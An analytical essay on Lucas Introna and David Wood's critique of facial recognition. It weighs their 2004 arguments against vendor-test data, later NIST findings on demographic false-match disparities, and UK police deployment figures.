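# Lucas Introna on the politics of facial recognition and algorithmic surveillance

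## The conceptual argument: why facial recognition escapes scrutiny

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images of known people, either to confirm a person's identity or to discover it. Lucas Introna has written about its politics since *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (Introna and Wood, 2004), which claimed that small design decisions in facial recognition can have political consequences and that the public is badly placed to notice them. Introna holds a chair in organisation, technology and ethics at Lancaster University and previously taught information systems at the University of Pretoria and the London School of Economics (Lancaster University, *Professor Lucas Introna*). His co-author David Wood, then an urban researcher at Newcastle, is now known as David Murakami Wood. He holds a research chair in surveillance and security studies at the University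 of Ottawa and co-founded *Surveillance & Society*, the journal that published the paper (University of Ottawa, *David Murakami Wood*).

The paper appeared in an issue on closed-circuit television (CCTV), three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed the market for biometrics, the measurement of bodily traits such as fingerprints or irises to establish identity. Introna and Wood write that before the attacks the industry was growing steadily and civil rights groups were increasingly opposing it. Within weeks of the attacks, members of the US Congress had introduced nearly 17 bills, some with tax benefits for companies that used biometrics. Facial recognition was particularly attractive because the equipment was fairly cheap, the person in front of the camera did not have to cooperate, and the offices that issue passports, driving licences and library cards already held the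 photographs. Introna and Wood distinguish CCTV that guards merely watch from algorithmic surveillance, a term they take from the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, in which a computer does more than record, for instance by comparing the faces of passers-by with those of known offenders.

### How a face search works

A search starts with software finding a face in an image from a still or video camera, which can be difficult in a crowd. The software normalises the face, correcting for things like size and position, and reduces it to a template, a short string of numbers that leaves out most of the information in the image. In FaceIt, the commercial product that Introna and Wood discuss most, a template could be as small as 84 bytes, the size of 84 typed characters. Some programs of the period recorded how far a face departed from a standard face computed from many others, while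 FaceIt used local features and the distances and angles between points such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Most newer systems use a neural network that learns from examples which numbers to record.

The software then compares the template of the new picture (the probe image) with the templates in a database of known faces (the gallery). A watchlist is a gallery of people someone is looking for. Each comparison yields a similarity score. If a score passes the threshold, which operators can normally set, an alarm alerts a member of staff, who looks at the two pictures and decides what to do.

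Verification compares a face with one stored image to check a claimed identity, as at a passport gate. Identification compares it with many to find out who the person is. Both can produce false positives, which match two different people, and false negatives, which fail to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Identification in a crowd is harder still because most of the people scanned are not on the watchlist. Suppose that 10,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the list. The system catches four of the five and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The operator gets four correct alarms and about ten false ones, so most of the alarms are wrong even though the system is right about 99.9 per cent of the people not on the list. Introna and Wood are concerned with who those ten people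 are.

### Design, exclusion and silence

Introna and Wood start from the political theorist Langdon Winner's thesis that technology is political. They take this to mean that a design includes some interests and excludes others, mostly without anyone intending it. Their example is the cash machine, whose designers assume a customer who can see and read the screen, remember a PIN and type it in. That assumption excludes customers who are blind or cannot remember a number. The designers believe they are only making transactions quicker for the average customer, and they are mostly right.

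So far the injustice is small, since the excluded customer can go into the branch. But then the banks close branches or start to charge for counter service, and the same customer is left without an alternative. No one at any bank decided to shut disabled people out, yet the result can look like a coherent strategy for doing so. Introna and Wood suspect that an "unauthored" strategy of this kind is emerging in facial recognition. The socio-technical network, meaning the devices, people, rules and habits within which a technology has its effects, multiplies the initial injustice. The banking example is an analogy, and they offer no figures on branch closures or on who lost access to an account. It applies to facial recognition only if the software treats some faces differently and the practices around it enlarge the difference, which are both empirical questions.

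In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2009) answers the objection that machines are neutral and only their uses are political. He considers a hammer, which can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone, and has no single effect common to all these uses. Brey replies that a consequence can be built into an artefact without occurring in every use, as long as it recurs across the central uses, the ones that explain why people keep making it. Pollution is built into petrol cars in this sense, even though a car in a museum pollutes nothing, because factories don't build cars for museums. A design can therefore have a politics that no designer intended, as Introna and Wood's argument requires. But Brey also holds that built-in consequences are easier to attribute to an artefact with a fixed context of use. A low overpass stops tall vehicles anywhere,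 but it keeps out a racial group only where that group travels by bus. Facial recognition has no such fixed context, since much the same software can serve a passport gate and a police watchlist. Its politics are therefore hard to locate in the code alone, and the case has to rest mainly on the network.

Introna and Wood argue that facial recognition goes unnoticed because software is a "silent" technology, a notion they take from a workshop paper Introna gave in 1998. They place "silent" and "salient" technology at opposite ends of a continuum and contrast them on five points, which the table applies to CCTV.

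| Silent technology | Salient technology | Facial recognition in CCTV |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden inside something else | Conspicuous, on the surface | New software on an old camera network leaves the cameras looking as they did |
| Passive: people take little part | Active: people take a fair part | Passers-by do nothing and consent to nothing, whereas a fingerprint scan needs a finger |
| Flexible, with open-ended uses | Stable, with firm uses | The same program can search for shoplifters, casino cheats or terrorism suspects |
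| Obscure in form, operation and outcome | Transparent in all of these | A passer-by cannot tell how the system reached a match, or that it reached one |
| Mobile, as software | Located, as hardware | Parts of the system can sit at different sites, and one operator can answer alarms from several |

Only some of these features belong to the software. Any program is mobile, but concealment is a choice made by whoever runs the cameras, and a sign at the station entrance would undo much of it.

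Obscurity matters most to Introna and Wood, who trace it to two sources. First, most of the code is proprietary, so outsiders can hardly ever see it. They add that even reading the code line by line would not settle much. The computer translates it through many layers, from program instructions down to electric currents in silicon, and the connection is almost impossible to trace while the program runs, so an inspector could not be sure that the code they had read was the code that was running. Second, the programs rely on statistical methods that only a handful of experts can interpret, and whose behaviour has surprised even those experts.

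The point about layers of translation seems too broad, since it also applies to payroll programs, which auditors manage to check. Ownership is a more serious obstacle, and the point about statistics has become stronger with time, since engineers often cannot explain why a deep neural network scored two faces as alike. Introna and Wood fear that these obstacles give facial recognition undeserved authority. People know that police officers have prejudices and have built procedures for questioning what officers do, but they tend to assume that machines are neutral. Even Gary Marx, a sociologist critical of surveillance, argued in 1995 that algorithmic surveillance offered a chance to eliminate discrimination.

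Introna and Wood compare facial recognition with a new motorway to show what the public misses. Before a motorway goes ahead, there are consultations and impact studies, and most informed people have some idea of its drawbacks for the economy, the neighbours and the environment. Nothing similar tends to happen before someone installs CCTV in a public place, or facial recognition in an airport or a shopping centre. The contrast is fair, but silence cannot fully explain it. An ordinary CCTV camera is a visible piece of hardware, which makes it salient on at least two of the five points, yet by their own account it escaped consultation too. Part of the cause must be that planning rules commonly require an inquiry for roads, and nobody had written similar rules for cameras.

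Introna and Wood depart from the most familiar objection to facial recognition, that it invades privacy. They say the common critiques rest on notions of privacy that "seem increasingly at odds with the world of automated systems". They make this claim in the abstract and the introduction and never argue it at length, but the rest of the paper suggests what they have in mind. Social life all but requires people to show their faces, so a face is hardly a secret. They also conclude that surveillance is fundamentally about sorting people more than watching them. If guards keep stopping a woman because the software too readily finds a match for her face, she has a complaint about unequal treatment even if the system deletes her picture at once. *Ethical aspects of facial recognition systems in public places* (2004), an essay from the same year that also uses FaceIt as its case, concentrates on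 balancing security against privacy and civil liberties, which does not by itself raise the question of whose faces produce the errors.

Still, the claim goes too far. The paper ends by recommending, among other things, a strong law to prohibit or control the circulation of people's face templates without due process, and a privacy advocate would ask for much the same. Privacy looks incomplete as a basis for criticism, but Introna and Wood have not shown it to be obsolete.

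### Judging a closed system by its outputs

Even if nobody can read a facial recognition system's code, anyone with enough photographs can run them through the system and count its mistakes. Doctors likewise rely on trial results to prescribe drugs whose mechanism they do not fully understand. Introna and Wood partly accept this argument. They write that performance under controlled conditions is the only recourse, and their main evidence comes from the Facial Recognition Vendor Tests of 2000 and 2002, in which companies submitted their products to a common trial in the United States. But they have two reservations. The tests measured efficiency and effectiveness and were not designed to find bias. The people who ran them were also interested parties, a group led by the US Department of Defense and dominated by military and intelligence bodies.

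Both reservations were reasonable in 2004, though the paper itself weakens them. The 2002 test reported differences by sex and age, which surprised those involved, so interested parties had published the finding that their critics later built on. The test could not examine race because its large image set consisted mostly of Mexican visa applicants. This shows a limit of judging a system by its outputs, since a test can reveal only the differences its designers have collected the images to measure.

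Public testing has since answered most of the complaint about efficiency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, has tested specifically for differences between demographic groups. Outsiders have also run tests, including a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited by DataEthics.eu, that looked for bias by gender and skin type in three common facial-analysis systems. Facial analysis guesses traits such as gender rather than matching identities, so the study bears on recognition only indirectly, but it shows that researchers can find bias in a commercial product without its maker's code.

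The complaint about interested parties has had a weaker answer. The measurement agency is a civilian body, but it is part of a government that buys and uses the technology, and it tests the programs that developers choose to submit. Laboratory tests can't show whether a given police force runs the same version, what threshold it sets or which gallery it searches. This is a more practical form of the old worry that the code inspected may not be the code executed, and here users' failure to disclose matters more than the software's opacity. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* ran a story, shared by the ethics blogger Kip Currier, with a headline stating that police seldom disclose their use of facial recognition despite false arrests. As late as July 2026, Bernot, Hasan and colleagues (2026) were classifying kinds of transparency in *Typology of transparency as best practice*, based on evidence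 from Australia's use of the technology. The algorithm has proved easier to examine from outside than Introna and Wood expected, but its use has not.

### Disclosive ethics

A year after the paper with Wood, Introna turned the argument into a method. He took its name from *Disclosive Computer Ethics*, in which Brey (2000) criticized computer ethics for dealing almost entirely with practices already in dispute, such as hacking or software theft, and passing over those that merely looked neutral. One of Brey's examples was the ranking of websites by search engines, which Introna had studied with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Brey proposed two stages of analysis. The analyst first asks whether a technology's design tends to undermine some value, using a common-sense definition of that value. The analyst applies moral theory only afterwards, to reach a more exact verdict and perhaps a policy.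 Brey suggested starting with justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy.

In *Disclosive ethics and information technology*, Introna (2005) follows Brey's suggestion "but also in quite a different manner". He describes design as a process of closure, in which decisions disappear into black boxes and increasingly complex socio-technical networks then enclose those boxes. In facial recognition, for example, an engineer might settle what the template records, a vendor might ship the product with a default threshold, and an airport might write a rule about what guards do after an alarm. By then the guard cannot reopen the engineer's choice and probably does not know there was one. Disclosive ethics, for Introna, means tracing this enclosure from the smallest technical detail through to social practice, and claiming a place for ethics wherever someone exercises power through a decision about design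 or use. This improves on the table of silent and salient features, which presents obscurity as a property of software, because it treats closure as something people do, sometimes on purpose, and could in principle do differently.

Introna and Brey disagree about how to treat values. According to Brey, Introna objects to choosing a set of values before the analysis starts, and wants to reveal the hidden politics and interests in a system without ranking the values it ought to serve. Brey calls this approach more descriptive than his own. It has some merit, since a list made in advance can narrow what the analyst sees. Introna and Wood's 2004 paper, for example, begins with the idea that facial recognition may change what people take for granted when they show their faces to strangers. Of Brey's four values, only privacy comes close to this concern, and it is the one Introna and Wood thought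 least suited to automated systems.

But Brey had already admitted in 2000 that nobody can show the moral importance of a design without some prior idea of what is morally important, and Introna's analysis rather confirms this. Introna finds that seemingly trivial biases in recognition rates can become significant political acts once the systems are in use. Recognition rates may differ between many kinds of groups, such as people with and without glasses or beards. Anyone who picks out the differences by race or age as the political ones assumes that those groups have a claim to equal treatment. Introna and Wood make this assumption openly in their paper when they appeal to equality before the law.

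## Laboratory tests: whose faces the systems get wrong

Introna and Wood's argument depends on evidence that facial recognition software makes more mistakes with some people's faces than with others'. They took most of this evidence from the Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002. Ten companies took their own computers and staff to a US naval base at Dahlgren, Virginia, and ran their programs on photographs the companies had never seen. In the main part, which eight of the ten completed, they had eleven days to compare 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people with one another, about 15 billion comparisons in all. The largest earlier evaluation had covered 1,196 people. The photographs came from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applicants and showed cooperative people from the front, usually against a white background, so the results show the software performing near its best.

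In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) reported that the best system put the right person first in 73 per cent of searches through the full gallery. Introna and Wood give this figure "at a false accept rate of 1%", which mixes up the identification and verification trials. In the identification trial, everyone searched for was in the gallery and the system only had to rank the matching image first, so the trial could not yield a false accept rate. The 1 per cent comes from the verification trial, where the two best systems accepted 90 per cent of genuine claims of identity and 1 per cent of impostors' claims.

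With probe photographs taken outdoors, the best systems verified only about half of the genuine claims at the same 1 per cent, even when both pictures dated from the same day. Introna and Wood attribute this to shadows, which the software coded as facial features. Identification rates also fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two pictures, and Introna and Wood cite a separate study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which mugshots taken 18 months apart gave a recognition rate of only 57 per cent.

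A third task, in which some probes showed people on a watchlist and others did not, came closest to a camera watching for wanted people. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unlisted people triggered an alarm, the best system caught 77 per cent of the people on a list of 25 and 69 per cent on a list of 300. At that setting, scanning 10,000 unlisted passers-by would raise about a hundred false alarms.

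### The calculation for 5.5 million faces

Police databases can be far larger than the test gallery, so Introna and Wood tried to estimate how often the software would identify people correctly in one. They used the British fingerprint database, with about 5.5 million records, as a guide to size. Phillips and colleagues had found that the best system identified 85 per cent of people in a gallery of 800, 83 per cent in one of 1,600 and 73 per cent in the full 37,437, a loss of two to three points with every doubling. Going from 37,437 to 5.5 million takes roughly 7.2 doublings, which at 2.5 points each is a loss of 18 points. Introna and Wood therefore expected the identification rate to fall from 73 to 55 per cent in ideal conditions and from 50 to 32 per cent in poor ones.

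The 55 per cent estimate is a fair guess. A loss of two points each time the number of faces doubled would give 59 per cent, and a loss of three would give 51. But Introna and Wood were extrapolating to a database almost 150 times larger than the largest one tested, which had 37,437 faces. In the full evaluation report, Phillips and colleagues left open whether the pattern continued beyond that size.

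The 32 per cent figure is wrong in principle because it is derived from a 50 per cent verification rate, which does not depend on the size of the gallery. An outdoor search among 5.5 million faces would no doubt have gone badly in 2002, but nobody can calculate how badly from that verification rate.

Current systems do far better than either number. Patrick Grother, who works at NIST and helped to run the 2002 test, describes a demonstration with his own face in *Face Recognition* (Grother 2026). He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, more than twice the size of the database that Introna and Wood imagined, and used ten algorithms to search it with other pictures of himself. The algorithms ranked the portrait first, with high scores, for pictures taken as late as 2021, pictures in shadow and one in full profile. The demonstration covers only one man's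 face, and a few harder pictures still failed. Grother concludes that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate, with exceptions that include twins and covered faces. Images from street cameras will often not be good enough to meet the quality condition.

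Ageing affects accuracy much less than it did. In searches of 1.6 million border photographs, Grother found that misses rose only slowly as the gap between pictures grew from ten to fifteen years, though people first photographed as teenagers remained difficult to recognise. The low accuracy that Introna and Wood described in 2004 was real, but it is no longer a good reason to doubt the technology in general.

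### Who was easier to recognise

Introna and Wood cared more about differences between people than about overall accuracy. Among the top systems of 2002, identification rates were six to nine points higher for men than for women. But Introna and Wood also repeat a contradictory result, that the best system identified 78 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women. This is almost certainly an error, because men and women each made up nearly half of the gallery, and 78 and 79 cannot average to the system's overall 73 per cent. A figure of 69 per cent for women would roughly fit both the overall rate and the nine-point gap. The error did not originate with Introna and Wood, since the same figures appear in the overview by Phillips and colleagues. In the full report, Phillips and colleagues state that every system identified men better than women.

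Age made a larger difference. The top systems identified on average 62 per cent of people aged 18 to 22 and 74 per cent of those aged 38 to 42, and the rate kept rising by about five points a decade until age 63. The gap between the sexes narrowed with age. Both effects remained when Phillips and colleagues built a gallery with equal numbers of men and women in every age group. They did not know the cause, but wondered whether beards helped or whether women's appearance varied more from day to day. They also had no control over which faces the companies had used to train their programs.

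For race, Introna and Wood drew on Givens and colleagues (2003), who had studied algorithms that record how far a face departs from a standard face. The study used balanced databases, controlled for other factors, and found that Asian and African-American faces were easier to recognise than white ones. Introna and Wood explained this by arguing that members of minorities tend to deviate most from a standard face, so their faces should stand out. Later reports, by contrast, describe higher error for these groups. Givens and colleagues also found that older faces were again easier to recognise than younger ones, but they did not confirm the gap between men and women.

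The visa photographs gave some support for this, even though 98.4 per cent of them showed people born in Mexico. Grother (2004), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, a supplement to the main report, separated out 639 applicants born in China. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the three leading systems ranked the right person first.

| System | Chinese applicants, gallery of 639 | General applicants, gallery of 639 | Chinese applicants, full gallery | General applicants, full gallery |
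|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 92 | 86 | 91 | 73 |
| Identix | 91 | 83 | 88 | 70 |
| Eyematic | 84 | 79 | 81 | 65 |

The Chinese applicants' advantage was five to eight points in the small galleries and 16 to 18 in the full one. Grother attributes the increase to the make-up of the full gallery. Few of its tens of thousands of Mexican faces were close matches for a Chinese face, so the system was in effect searching a much smaller gallery. The first two columns are the fairer comparison, and the Chinese applicants still have an advantage there. Seven of the eight systems showed this advantage, while the eighth, Viisage, did worse with Chinese applicants.

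These results are hard to reconcile with what the vendors were telling customers. According to its technical specification, FaceIt "performs equally well on all races and both genders". Identix, which made FaceIt, took part in the 2002 test, and its system recognised men better than women and Chinese applicants better than the rest. Oddly, Introna and Wood respond less bluntly than their evidence would have allowed. They write that one could call such claims correct "in a certain sense", and object mainly that the claims present the technology as neutral.

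Gary Marx's 1995 suggestion that automation could remove discrimination is easier to defend, because he was describing a possibility. Testers can measure a program's errors for each group and developers can work to reduce the gap, which is harder to do with the prejudices of a police force. But the 2002 results show that software does not automatically treat groups equally.

### From easy recognition to false alarms

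The differences between groups described so far all concern false negatives, where the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. Introna and Wood worry more about people who are not on any list. They infer that because software recognises some groups more easily, it will wrongly flag those groups more often. This does not follow, because a false positive is a match between pictures of two different people.

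Suppose a system reports a match at any score above 80. Two pictures of the same person typically score 85 in one group and 95 in another, so the system misses fewer people in the second group. We can't tell from these scores how often the system would mistake one person in the second group for another, so that has to be tested separately, by comparing pictures of strangers. Two strangers from that group might typically score 20, which would make false alarms very rare, or 75, which would make them common.

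If anything, Introna and Wood's own explanation suggests the opposite. If minority faces are easy to recognise because they are distinctive, their templates should lie far from other people's, and a passer-by from a minority should rarely resemble anyone on the watchlist.

The inference could still hold if the software captures what sets a group apart from the majority but little of what distinguishes its members from each other. A member of the group would then be easy to find in a gallery of mostly other people, and also easy to confuse with another member who was on the list. This hypothesis is sensible, but the results that Introna and Wood take from Givens and colleagues are about recognition, so they cannot test it.

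The 2002 test contained direct evidence on how false positives differed by sex. Phillips and colleagues found that all eight systems verified men more reliably than women, but four had fewer false accepts for men and four had fewer for women. The system from Identix, the maker of FaceIt, was in the second group, so it missed women more often than men but wrongly accepted them less often. The gaps in false accepts were about a tenth the size of those in verification, but the false accept rate was itself only around 1 per cent. At that level, a rise of half a percentage point means 50 per cent more false matches.

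### What later tests measured

The best-known result on bias in this area comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It therefore concerns neither kind of error. Journalists repeated the error rate for black women, which was nearly 35 per cent. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that this work did not assess facial recognition at all. The association speaks for companies that sell security equipment, but it is right about this, and it can quote NIST in support. *Gender Shades* gave reason to suspect that other face software also worked badly for black women, but this still needed testing.

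For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and tested both verification and searches of a gallery. NIST found that false negative rates often varied between groups by a factor of less than three, in a pattern that depended on the algorithm. False positive rates varied more, often by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. In good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Many of the algorithms showed such differences, though not all.

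Introna and Wood were right to fear that false alarms would fall more heavily on some minorities, although the evidence they had in 2004 did not show it. The finding they used as a premise, that Asian and African-American faces are easier to recognise, may have been true of the algorithms that Givens and colleagues studied, but it is not a general rule because false negatives vary from one algorithm to another. They also guessed that the differences were "probably in the order of 5-10%", which is far too low for false positives.

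The 2002 results on sex and age have held up better. Grother still finds men easier to recognise than women, except in their teens, and puts the best accuracy between the ages of 30 and 60. For example, among people first photographed as young teenagers and searched for ten years later, a 2024 algorithm from the company Clearview AI missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men. Some of the remaining differences in misses may come from the camera. If a camera exposes dark skin badly, even an unbiased algorithm will miss more dark-skinned people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of algorithms whose summary table dates from March 2025, lists misses (false negatives) separately from false matches and warns that misses depend strongly on image quality.

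Better photographs will not remove the gap in false positives, because NIST found it in good photographs. The general rise in accuracy has not removed it either. In 2019 NIST expected the most accurate algorithms to show smaller differences because they make fewer errors. But in one result that Grother highlighted in June 2026, about 1 search in 16 produced a false match for East Asian women, roughly 80 times the rate of about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

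In the same presentation, Grother compared men aged 20 to 35 from many countries, using one algorithm and the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two different men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. When one man came from Poland and the other from Ghana, the rate was around one in a million. This pattern fits the extra assumption that could have made Introna and Wood's inference valid, namely that the software separates the groups easily but has more trouble telling the members of one group apart.

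Who gets the false alarms also depends on the watchlist, not just the algorithm. A Ghanaian man who walks past a camera is very unlikely to set it off if everyone on the watchlist is Polish. If the list contains many West African men, his chances of a false match rise steeply, and they rise more than a Polish man's would against a list of Poles. The people who compile the watchlist therefore help determine whose faces the system gets wrong.

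## Deployed systems: how small biases grow in use

How much a false alarm harms the person it picks out depends on the staff who respond to it. Introna and Wood wanted someone to study facial recognition in use, as Norris and Armstrong had studied ordinary CCTV. But few systems were running in 2004, and Introna and Wood doubted that researchers would soon get access to them, so they described what they considered a "highly probable scenario".

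The process starts with ordinary bad conditions, such as a crowd, a large database and an old photograph of the suspect. The software then misses most of the people it is meant to find, unless operators set the threshold so low that it also raises many false alarms. Introna and Wood expect operators to react to the false alarms either by treating every alarm as false, which makes the system useless, or by raising the threshold. A higher threshold makes alarms rarer, and operators then assume that the system is working better. An operator who compares the two pictures and sees two different men may decide that the software has detected something he missed. Introna and Wood think this is likely because people are poor at matching faces under pressure, and they cite a 1997 study by Kemp and colleagues on photographs and credit card fraud. If the person belongs to a group that the guards already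 distrust, prejudice will make the scrutiny harsher. Staff might also keep the false alarms on file "just in case", though Introna and Wood do not predict that they will.

An invented example shows how biases at successive steps multiply. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera, 90,000 from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, and none of them is on the watchlist. The software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 people from the majority and 3 in 10,000 from the minority, which produces nine false alarms for the majority and three for the minority. The minority makes up a tenth of the crowd but receives a quarter of the false alarms. The guards then dismiss two-thirds of the alarms for the majority but only one-third of those for the minority, so they stop three people from the majority and two from the minority. Members of the minority are therefore three times as likely as members of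 the majority to set off the alarm, and six times as likely to be stopped.

Raising the threshold can also make the remaining false alarms more unequal. If it cut the majority's rate to a tenth but the minority's only to a fifth, false alarms per million passers-by could fall from 90 to 9 for the majority and from 30 to 6 for the minority, raising the minority's share from 25 to 40 per cent. This can happen when the software generally gives pairs of strangers in one group slightly higher similarity scores, because a small difference in typical scores has a proportionally larger effect on false alarms the further the threshold is from those scores. With other patterns of scores the gap would shrink, so operators have to measure the effect at the threshold they use.

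### Four early installations

The 2004 paper reports how facial recognition performed in the field. Police in Tampa, Florida, abandoned their system because of its false alarms, and as far as anyone could establish it had never identified a wanted person. At Palm Beach International Airport, a system with 250 images in its gallery identified people correctly only 47 per cent of the time in a trial with 15 volunteers. In Newham, in east London, the police admitted that FaceIt had not identified anyone, even with a small watchlist. It missed a *Guardian* journalist on the list who deliberately presented himself in both of the zones that the cameras covered. A former director of Britain's Police Information Technology Organisation still wrote of the "success" of a facial recognition scheme in London's East End, which Introna and Wood take to mean Newham.

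Only Tampa supports the first half of the scenario, in which false alarms overwhelm the staff. The systems in Palm Beach and Newham missed faces, which counts against the vendors' claims but doesn't show whether innocent people come under suspicion. Introna and Wood have one case for the second half, in which operators defer to the machine and prejudice takes over, and they call it "anecdotal".

An article in *Discover* magazine described the facial recognition system at Fresno Yosemite International Airport in California. A vice-president of Pelco told the magazine that the system produced about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. Soon after its installation, a man who, in the magazine's words, "looked as if he might be from the Middle East" set it off. The FBI detained him, and he spent the night in a hotel and caught his flight the next day.

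The passage that Introna and Wood quote gives no reason why the FBI held the traveller at Fresno. They infer that his appearance was the reason, allow that "there could be many explanations", and then conclude that the case "clearly demonstrates" their scenario. The case is suggestive at most, because nobody reports that an operator saw two different faces and trusted the software anyway, and that is the step most in need of evidence. It does show that a single false alarm can make an innocent traveller lose a night.

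Introna and Wood also argue that because the false alarm rate was only one in 750, staff must have thought each alarm meant something. But at that rate, an airport scanning 7,500 passengers a day would have ten false alarms daily and probably no terrorist for months. Staff who kept count would soon have learned to expect each alarm to be false.

### Live cameras in Britain

British police now publish much of the information that was missing in 2004. In live facial recognition, a camera system compares passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop the people it flags. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives a consultancy's count of 613 deployments by ten forces between 2015 and September 2025, which scanned 13.3 million faces. More than three-quarters of the deployments were in 2024 and 2025.

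The fullest figures come from London's Metropolitan Police. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The ten false alerts amount to about one for every 300,000 faces, compared with one in 750 at Fresno. SW Londoner, a local news site, reports that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, although the first figure could be based on as few as eight alerts. The scenario's initial flood of false alarms has not occurred in London. These figures do not include wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise.

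The next step in the scenario is now easier to believe, because when more than 99 per cent of alerts are correct, an officer has good reason to trust them and little practice in spotting the exceptions. Even so, officers do not seem to have deferred to the software for long. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that they let four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none of them. This is the force's own account of ten encounters, but it is more direct evidence about human review than anything from Fresno.

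Eight of the ten people were Black. In the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met replies that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". Even ten cases can rule out some explanations, however. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so chance is a plausible explanation only if nearly half of the people scanned were Black. Roughly one in seven Londoners is Black. If the people scanned had resembled the city's population and everyone had faced the same risk, the probability of eight or more of ten false alerts falling on Black people would be less than 1 in 100,000.

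The people the cameras scan are not a cross-section of London, however. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026). Location must account for some of the imbalance, but an area's Black population can be well above average and still far below 44 per cent. The watchlist may account for more of it. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told SW Londoner that the list is "disproportionately targeted towards ethnic minorities". Grother's comparison of Polish and Ghanaian men suggests that such a list would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by. To separate these causes, the Met would have to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans, and test the software on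 both.

### What the police gain

The case for live facial recognition rests mainly on arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests that year to the cameras, over a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspects in rape and strangulation cases. More than 1,000 people arrested since the Met began using the technology had been charged or cautioned, out of a total of over 1,400, whereas Tampa and Newham had no identifications to report.

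The Met then tried cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent against the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. The arrests are good evidence that the system finds wanted people, though police might have caught some of them later by other means. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, because the comparison is only with the same area a year earlier and not with a similar area that had no cameras.

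Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a railway trial by the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces, slightly more than in Croydon, but led directly to no arrests. The trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. The benefit evidently depends heavily on where the cameras are placed and whom the police are looking for.

A correct match may also lead to a stop that is open to reasonable objection. The Home Office says that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were also correctly matched, and police let them go. Big Brother Watch (2025) complains that most of the people flagged in the Met's annual figures were not wanted for arrest, which fits with 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. A count of false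 alerts omits stops that follow correct matches, though some of these may have been useful, since police have a duty to supervise sex offenders.

### Searches after the event

In a retrospective search, police compare a picture from an investigation, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with photographs they already hold. UK forces make about 25,000 such searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million searchable custody photographs. The algorithm comes from Cognitec, which also took part in the 2002 vendor test.

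The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this algorithm for the Home Office. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that when the right person was in the gallery, the search found them more than 99 per cent of the time. It also reports that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. The *Summary* does not name the groups or give the size of the difference. The government thus confirmed that a biased algorithm was in national use, and that the bias was in false positives, the kind of error that Introna and Wood feared.

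The Home Office responded by buying another algorithm, which it said police could use "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026 it had dropped the condition about settings and was describing the new algorithm as "without bias", promising that forces could adopt it from 2027. If a force chose a lower threshold to get more leads, the difference between groups might return. Police forces have an interest in more leads, and Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cites a Liberty Investigates investigation whose headline was that UK forces had "lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology".

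In the meantime, protection against the known bias depends on people. A trained operator compares the pictures, then an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms and looks for other evidence. The government says these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. They probably do, but visual comparison is a weak safeguard. The software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so its wrong candidates will tend to be lookalikes, which are the hardest for a human to reject. The officer also knows that the operator has already confirmed the match. Introna and Wood cite a 2002 review by the legal scholar Michael Bromby, who considered facial recognition a significant improvement on human identification. If the software is better at the task, a person looking at the same two pictures cannot be relied on to correct it. Other evidence, such as an alibi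 or a phone record, does not depend on comparing faces.

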